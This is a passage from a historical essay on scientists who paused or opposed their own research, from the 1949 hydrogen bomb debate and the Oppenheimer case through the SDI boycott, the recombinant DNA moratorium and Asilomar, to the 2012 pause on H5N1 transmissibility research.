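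In a hydrogen bomb, an ordinary fission bomb ignites deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, although only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once designers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The practical limit was what an aircraft could carry, though a ship or submarine could carry much more. The committee did not oppose all nuclear weapons, and in the same report it recommended intensifying work on battlefield atomic weapons and looking for ways to produce more fissionable material.

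None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme. They disagreed about whether a promise not to build the bomb should have conditions.

Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that its only distinctive use was to devastate a vast area, so deciding to use it meant deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They saw little military need for it, because the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also didn't think that building it would deter the Soviets from doing the same. They wrote that it "should never be produced", which amounts to relinquishment. But in the next sentence they wrote of avoiding a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes", which sounds more like a moratorium.

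Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied restraint to what other countries did. They wanted the President to declare that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought the United States would very probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if anyone used a hydrogen bomb. In the two-team example, detection would make it easier to trust the rival, and the atomic stockpile would make it less dangerous to be the only one holding back. Detection was a realistic hope, because the United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test from its radioactive debris. But a test would reveal a violation only after most of the design work was done.

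Three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In a report that the State Department later reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission told Truman that it could not itself settle the question.

Teller had made part of his case to Fermi in October 1945, when he wrote that if the bomb was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but could not prevent it. He also thought international control would be more stable if everyone knew how large the problem was. In 1949 Teller and his allies mainly feared that the Soviets would build the bomb first. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied for it in Washington. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds.

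The two sides disagreed about whether American restraint would influence Moscow, and about how much it would matter if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb first. Strauss was probably right that restraint would not influence Moscow. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the committee on the second question. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he judged its advice basically correct. He did not think a temporary Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would have been disastrous, because in 1952 the United States tested a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

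Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and said the United States had no choice. The recommended restraint therefore lasted only about three months, while the government was deciding.

Several of the physicists who had lost the argument then worked on the bomb. Fermi did calculations for it at Los Alamos that summer. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division there during the war, at first declined to join but did so after the Korean War began. Early calculations cast doubt on Teller's original design. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer later called this approach "technically so sweet" that one could not argue against trying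 it. The committee had given both moral and technical reasons for caution, and the new design undermined the technical ones. American scientists tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952, three years after the committee's advice.

### The case against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. One of his reasons was that Oppenheimer had worked to slow work on the hydrogen bomb. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and its general manager was Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition to his superiors in 1945. Nichols sent Oppenheimer a list of charges, most of them about his Communist friends and relatives. The last charge was that he had opposed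 the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged others from working on it.

A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not meant "unqualified and permanent opposition". Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, then read back the sentence saying the bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer conceded that the committee had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Seaborg, who missed the 1949 meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he would need to hear good arguments before advising against the bomb.

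The best evidence against Oppenheimer concerned his conduct in a security matter rather than his views on weapons. In 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then gave security officers a false account of it. He admitted at the hearing that he had invented the story.

In 1954, a security board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing" and said the programme would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The Commission's majority based its decision on his associations and what it called defects of character, not on his advice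 about the bomb.

Officially, Oppenheimer did not lose his clearance because of his advice against the hydrogen bomb. But the Commission, including Strauss, had known about Chevalier and the Communist associations when it unanimously cleared him in 1947, so his past alone had not been enough to exclude him. The advice alone was not enough either, since Conant, Fermi and Rabi had given it too and kept their clearances, and Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Most likely, the quarrel over the bomb gave powerful people a reason to reopen his case, and his past made him unusually easy to attack. Other things had also changed since 1947. Oppenheimer had humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing in 1949, the country had become more fearful of Communists, and Oppenheimer had visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

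Many leading physicists defended Oppenheimer at his security hearing. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces testimony from Fermi, Bethe, Conant and Rabi. Rabi thought the hearing was unnecessary because the government could simply stop consulting Oppenheimer if it no longer wanted his advice. Teller told the board that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more.

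When Teller visited Los Alamos that summer, Robert Christy, an old friend who had once shared a house with him, refused to shake his hand. Many others avoided him, and he later described the experience as a kind of exile. Colleagues had argued with Teller about the hydrogen bomb for years without cutting him off to this extent, but they would not forgive his testimony against Oppenheimer. Most of what is known about the shunning comes from memoirs, which are better evidence of how deeply it hurt than of how many physicists took part. The shunning did little harm to Teller's standing with the government, and he went on to direct the Livermore laboratory and advise presidents.

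In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance because the Commission had broken its own rules. For example, it had not let Oppenheimer's lawyers see some of the documents that its attorney, Roger Robb, used at the hearing. Granholm did not decide whether a fair hearing would have restored his clearance.

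### The boycott of Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a panel on the computing the system would need. He resigned in June 1985, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day, because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for the system. He had no general objection to military work.

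Parnas set out his reasons in essays published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The programmers would have to specify how the system should recognise missiles and decoys, but the enemy would control how these looked and behaved. The system would have to keep working while an attack destroyed parts of it in unpredictable combinations. Engineers normally make large programs dependable by using them and correcting the errors they find, but nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would be over before anyone could fix the code. The United States would keep its own missiles because it could never be sure the defence would work, and the Soviets would build more because they could not be sure it would fail.

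The rest of the panel answered in December that the software was feasible if groups of weapons could operate with little central coordination. The dispute was partly about the system's purpose. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* quoted Simon Worden, an SDI official, complaining that physicists wrongly thought the aim was a "perfect defense". Parnas's argument is much weaker against a partial defence meant only to make an attacker less confident, but Reagan had promised much more than that. By Parnas's account, some colleagues who stayed did not dispute his conclusion but told him that the government would spend the money anyway, so they might as well put it to good use.

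Other academics organised a boycott. In spring 1985 the science office of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) reported about three thousand inquiries from researchers and called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming". Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote pledges to counter this impression. Signers of the text reproduced by the American Physical Society promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", arguing that researchers who took the money would lend the programme their institutions' prestige. They could have refused the money silently, as the Society's *Interface with the Public* notes, but the pledge was also a message to Congress and the public.

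By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed the pledge, Physics Today reported. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) put the share of Harvard physicists who had signed at a third. By May 1986 the organisers had pledges from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including majorities in 59 physics departments. That October they reported pledges from nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading departments, according to a news story quoted alongside *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985), a similar declaration by computer scientists at Berkeley.

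Physicists who signed the petition did not necessarily represent those who never saw it, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 percent. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of research the pledge asked them to refuse, by 77 to 21 percent.

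Supporters of SDI organised too. About 90 scientists, half of them physicists, joined a committee that argued it was unscientific to oppose SDI so early in its development. Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" in putting pressure on colleagues. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. The university's vice-president for research saw no real threat to people who wanted to do the work.

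The pledge probably had little direct effect on the research. Worden said that few engineers had signed and that SDI involved very little basic research, so the boycott was strongest among the people the programme needed least. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. The political effect is harder to judge. Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for but still provided billions of dollars a year, so an article listed in Science for the People (1988) was premature in its subtitle, "How scientists are stopping SDI". Doubts about cost and treaties would have limited the budget in any case. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the programme and shifted its emphasis to shorter-range missiles.

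### Who did the punishing

Officials did most of the punishing, and their power depended on what an objector needed from them. Wiener had a professorship and wanted no military money, so they could do little to him. Oppenheimer's influence on weapons policy depended on his access to secrets, so he lost that influence when he lost his clearance. Professors could pledge to refuse SDI grants, but employees of government and industrial laboratories might have had to resign to keep the same pledge. Critics in those laboratories instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit the programme. Even professors faced some risk if they relied on other military funds. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee in 1985 that he did not want his department's money going to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research.

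Colleagues argued with objectors and sometimes helped officials defeat them, as Compton and Oppenheimer did in 1945. But the only person they are known to have shunned in these cases was Teller, who had sided with the government against Oppenheimer. The government took away Oppenheimer's clearance, but most of his profession still respected him, and he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

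The Atomic Energy Commission gave Teller its Enrico Fermi Award in 1962. A year later it gave the award to Oppenheimer, whom Teller had recommended. The two men shook hands at the ceremony, but the government did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance.

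## Why did biologists agree to halt recombinant DNA experiments in 1974?

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, such as a frog gene and a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. If they put the joined molecule into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign gene as it multiplies. This gives researchers a large supply of the gene to study, and sometimes of the protein it codes for.

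Unlike the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA could stop the work without persuading a president, because they and their colleagues ran the experiments.

### An objection to one experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object.

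Berg was indignant. Mertz recalls him asking, "who is this kook?" in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute. But he consulted colleagues, including virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. That autumn he told his laboratory to postpone putting the virus into *E. coli*, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg had no hard data showing a danger, but he could not convince himself that there was no risk, and he doubted that he had the right to accept any risk for the people around him.

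A group that held back alone could lose credit to others. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz found a much simpler way to join DNA in 1972. She used it to combine SV40 with a plasmid, then destroyed the molecules instead of putting them into bacteria. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, cloned bacterial genes using the same enzyme. They later cloned frog genes with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique, and Berg was upset that his group had lost priority. In a 1977 interview Mertz described dropping the work as her own choice, though she has also called the decision "above my pay grade".

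Private requests for caution also met resistance. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share certain viruses carrying SV40 genes unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, approached Lewis without introducing himself and listed ways of forcing him to hand over the viruses. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later made recipients sign an agreement, which some broke, according to Fredrickson.

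### How the worry became a public letter

In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that the known viruses had caused any human cancer. But laboratory workers did catch viruses. When Berg had his staff tested around this time, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none was ill. Francis Black of Yale told the meeting that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives cancer research would save. Watson objected that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments.

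That June, Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting, that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the problem, and they agreed to publish the request. The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee.

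By then, Berg and Cohen were getting frequent calls from researchers who wanted plasmids. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that some of these researchers planned to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and that he was "really shocked".

On 17 April 1974 Berg met Watson, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder at MIT. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They drafted a letter. Cohen had earlier asked to join the committee, but Berg reportedly turned him down because Berg wanted cancer researchers. When Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended, he threatened to write a rival letter with Boyer. Berg then invited both to sign, along with Ronald Davis and David Hogness of Stanford. The eleven signers now included the inventors of the technique and the suppliers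 of its main materials.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the document to look like a private letter to colleagues, so the group became an official committee under the National Research Council. Breit had organised the review of fission papers through the same council in 1940.

### Exactly what the signers asked for

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

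- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have, or plasmids that combined resistance to clinically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, to other viral DNA or to anything else that copies itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not to stop, experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had done with frog genes. Other recombinant DNA work could also continue, so the pause did not cover the whole field, though people often describe it that way.

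The deferral would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The deferral was a moratorium, although they never used that word. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

### Why laboratories complied

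Some colleagues resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British microbiologist who had long studied plasmids, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the statement "had been presented less pompously". Philip Abelson, whose neptunium letter had upset physicists in 1940 and who now edited *Science*, worried that the debate would needlessly disturb the public. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signers a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own type 1 experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions.

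Despite the protests, the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace (2015) reaches the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*. Nobody enforced the halt, so "universally" presumably means that no violation came to light.

Few laboratories had to stop. There seems to be no exact count, but the signers wrote of "several groups" planning to use the technique more widely. The zoologist Matthew Cobb told Distillations that the organisers could appeal to everyone because "they knew everybody". For a while Cohen's plasmid was the only one suitable for this work, so researchers had to ask him for it, and many told him what they wanted to do. He and Berg knew much more about their rivals' plans than Szilard could in 1939.

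Biologists also gave up little by agreeing to the halt. It lasted seven months, and most research in the field could continue. Grace reports that the organisers limited the list of halted experiments partly to make it more acceptable. Baltimore set aside his own polio experiments. Because everyone was pausing at the same time, a researcher who complied was much less likely to be beaten to a result than Mertz had been.

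Funders began to back the request almost at once. In the summer of 1974, the French government's research agency imposed a similar halt through its grant reviews. American researchers complied before NIH had any binding rules. Their compliance is good evidence that voluntary restraint can work for seven months, but much weaker evidence that they would have kept it up for years.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

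About 150 molecular biologists, 90 of them American, returned to Asilomar on 24 February 1975 to decide how to end the halt. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on bacterial genetics, feared detailed recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Because nobody could measure the risks, Watson now wanted to lift the halt without the categorical restrictions one working group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed since he signed the letter in July, and the conference tapes contain no reply.

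Anderson asked the same working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. His concern was fair, since much depended on whether laboratory *E. coli* could survive and spread outside the lab. He and another British researcher presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for most participants to absorb it.

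By Wednesday evening they had agreed on very little. Singer and her husband Daniel, a lawyer, had privately asked the law professor Alexander Capron to unsettle the audience. Capron told the scientists that freedom of thought did not include freedom to injure others, and that they were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits for society. Another law professor, Roger Dworkin, warned them of multimillion-dollar lawsuits and a federal law requiring employers to keep workplaces free from hazards. Berg later said that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

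Berg had another reason to hurry. He had learned a few weeks earlier that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. If the journalists had found out, the meeting could have looked like an attempt by scientists to protect their profits.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with appropriate safeguards. When Berg called for a final show of hands on the whole statement, only four or five people opposed it, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected to endorsing wording he had not seen.

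The agreement was probably shallower than this suggests. Anderson voted yes because he had not had time to consider the issues and did not want to be completely negative. Cohen and Boyer later claimed that some participants had been afraid to speak or vote honestly, although both were unhappy with the process.

### The rules that let work resume

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out a scale of precautions to match the estimated risk. These included physical barriers and the use of weakened bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, a biological approach that Sydney Brenner of Cambridge had championed at the meeting.

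| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that produces sprays |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
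| High | Experiments that could produce severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; cultures over 10 litres that could make harmful products | None judged adequate |

Some researchers faced tighter restrictions after the halt ended. In July 1974, a biologist could clone mammalian genes after careful thought, but the Asilomar rules required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, which other researchers were still developing. Cohen complained that waiting for these bacteria was like waiting "for the Messiah".

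The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Since NIH funded most of the research, nearly every academic biologist had to follow them. Companies did not have to, but Grace found that they generally complied anyway, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. However, Yi notes that researchers in San Francisco broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

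Scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators away, but the publicity drew legislators' attention. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt. A review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, then heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and on its advice the city turned the NIH guidelines into local law. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that rules like these ended up helping the Boston area's biotechnology industry.

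By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a licensing commission made up mostly of non-scientists. Berg and many colleagues fought the bills, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own. Congress was too divided to pass any law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

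Meanwhile the evidence became more reassuring. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. In a letter he drafted in February 1978 but never published, Berg counted more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm. That count is weak evidence by itself, because researchers had been taking precautions and a rare disaster might not show up in 250 studies. The findings about K-12 were more informative because they directly concerned how an epidemic could start.

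NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. The organisers of Asilomar had planned for this, wanting standards that began strict and were regularly reassessed. Because the guidelines were conditions of NIH funding, NIH could revise them without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

### Critics who wanted stricter limits

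Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the 1975 Asilomar meeting an open letter urging biologists to continue the halt until the public had a say. The group did not believe molecular biologists could wisely regulate the work alone. The nine signers included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had isolated the first gene in 1969 and then called a press conference to warn about its possible misuse. The organisers distributed the letter but held no formal discussion of it. Beckwith had declined a late invitation to the meeting because he did not want to be the only person there who favoured stopping altogether.

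Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at Caltech, did attend. He argued that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms crossed a barrier that evolution had maintained, and he wanted to confine the work to a few secure laboratories. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose research had helped Watson and Francis Crick find the structure of DNA, thought NIH was asking the wrong question. In a 1976 letter to *Science* he warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". Better containment would answer objections about accidents, but not doubts about whether biologists had any right to make such organisms.

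Supporters of the research were impatient with these critics, but there is little sign that they tried to drive them out of science. Sinsheimer became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1977. Baltimore debated the Nobel laureate George Wald, an opponent of the research, before the Cambridge review board. The critics had much less influence over the national rules, because the organisers had settled the framework before most of them were heard.

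Lewis's experience was similar. At Asilomar he asked in a one-man minority report that experiments with animal viruses wait for safer plasmids and bacteria. A day later his working group revised its recommendations to endorse both physical and biological containment. He had more influence than the outside critics, but he wanted the research done more safely, while they questioned whether to do it.

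### Signers who regretted the alarm

Watson became the loudest critic of the halt. He called himself a "jackass" for signing the 1974 letter and called the halt "a silly emotional response". Cohen later said the signers had raised concerns "coming out of thin air", and Boyer thought everyone had "perhaps overreacted somewhat". Their colleagues did not punish them for changing their minds. Watson continued to run Cold Spring Harbor, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his long campaign against legislation. In 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique.

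Berg's view was more mixed. In 1977 he wrote to a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues. Asked on television that March whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but he did not know whether he would do it again. He grew prouder of Asilomar as he aged. Calling for the halt did not keep him from winning a Nobel Prize in 1980.

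The feared organisms never appeared, but that does not prove the signers were wrong in 1974. They had never claimed that disaster was likely, and a small chance of an epidemic could justify a seven-month delay. Cohen's complaint about missing data is a stronger objection to the rules that followed. Those rules lasted for years, and better use of Anderson's expertise might have shortened them. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known better.

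### Who decided what counted as a risk

Historians and social scientists have mostly criticised Asilomar for what its organisers left out. Baltimore announced at the start that the participants would not discuss biological weapons or medical and commercial uses. One working group nevertheless recommended an international treaty against military applications. Sheldon Krimsky, a leading historian of the controversy, also objected that Berg had controlled the invitations and included few experts in public health, the environment or worker safety.

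In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) summarise a broader version of this criticism while attacking later attempts to copy the Asilomar model for AI. They argue that by defining the problem as laboratory safety, the experts made themselves the best qualified to solve it. The public could react to the technology but had little say in what it was for. Ben Hurlbut, one of the scholars they discuss, argues that a technology should be shaped by collective ideas of the public good, and not only by the people who stand to profit from it.

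Berg replied that the organisers had deliberately narrowed the agenda because they had only a few days, the danger to public health seemed urgent, and the other applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". He and Baltimore also thought the meeting had succeeded because it kept to questions scientists could answer. Even Krimsky conceded that opening up the process would have risked losing control of the issues.

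Berg's defence is fairly convincing for human genetic engineering, which nobody could yet do, although *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that scientists and the public were already discussing it widely. The defence is much less convincing for commerce, because Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the meeting, Berg knew about it, and Boyer founded Genentech the following year.

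In 2000 Capron helped bring many of the original organisers back to Asilomar, this time with philosophers, historians and government officials. They agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and too many scientists now had money at stake.

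## Why did later calls to halt work in biology meet such different responses?

Since Asilomar, biologists have asked one another to stop three other kinds of work. Some researchers were altering viruses in ways that helped the viruses spread between mammals. Others wanted to edit the genes of human embryos and let the embryos develop into children, who would pass the changes on. A few hoped to build mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

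| | More transmissible viruses | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asked** | The researchers themselves in 2012; scientists from many other specialties in 2014 | Pioneers of gene editing, and companies developing other gene therapies | 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards it |
| **What would stop** | Certain experiments on a few viruses | Pregnancies with edited embryos | The creation of mirror bacteria |
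| **Who would lose** | Virologists with grants, staff and students | Very few people at first, later some start-up companies | Very few laboratories so far |
| **What colleagues said** | They split into rival camps | Most opposed any use yet, but they disagreed about a moratorium | Most agreed, but they disagreed about related research |
| **What followed** | A one-year voluntary pause, a three-year US funding pause and, in 2026, a US funding ban | No global moratorium, but bans in many countries and one known experimenter who went ahead | Refusals by several funders and, in 2026, a US funding ban |

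### The flu papers and the researchers' own pause

In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research others could misuse, read two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. More than half of the few people known to have caught this flu had died, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

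*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the board had no legal power over the journals, *Science* and *Nature*. It recommended that they publish the papers without the details most useful to an attacker. The journals were willing to do this if scientists who needed the details could still get them. But officials soon dropped this option, so in March 2012 the board had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument for sharing the results compelling, but he told Undark that afterward he thought, "what if something bad does happen?" (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024).

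Secrecy suited flu researchers much less than it had suited the physicists of 1940. Physicists could use secret measurements in a secret project, but the flu researchers justified their experiments by saying the results would help health officials prepare for a pandemic. That was hard to reconcile with keeping the results secret.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily in mammals. They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Such pauses are rare. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) names only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium.

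Unlike the 1974 signers, the flu researchers did not doubt that their own experiments were safe. Their letter blamed the controversy on a "perceived fear" of an accident and assured the public that their laboratories were secure. Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried about governments stepping in and said of the pause, "It's a pity that it has come to this" (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, praised the researchers and said they had not wanted an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, also welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to work out an international plan.

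The researchers kept extending the pause, and it lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for safe work and others were close, so researchers with approval from their governments and institutions should resume. The original signers and one new colleague ended the pause in January 2013. A month later, the US health department published seven conditions for funding such work, including that the virus could arise naturally and that researchers had no safer way to answer the same question.

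The pause was a success in that laboratories adopted it, and it was easy to arrange. Imperiale guesses that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest experiments of this kind. Largely the same people asked for the pause and had to observe it, and they could end it when they chose.

### The two petitions of 2014

People often call these experiments gain-of-function research. The term is confusing because biologists also use it for any experiment that gives an organism a new property, and most of those are harmless.

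Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that the experiments' benefits justified their risks. He had noticed that the same mutation could weaken a flu virus in the laboratory and help a later strain in nature, so laboratory findings might mislead health officials. In 2014 he and a co-author used records of laboratory infections to argue that each such study carried a small but real chance of starting a pandemic. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the infection data. Kawaoka said his work had already been useful by showing that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines.

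That July, Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of them wanted to ask the government for a moratorium, but others thought this too hostile to experiments. They called themselves the Cambridge Working Group and wrote in a statement that researchers should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed the statement, which amounted to a call for a moratorium without using the word.

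The group was lucky in its timing. In the preceding weeks, staff at a government laboratory had been exposed to anthrax, and officials had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. The public had also learned that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus.

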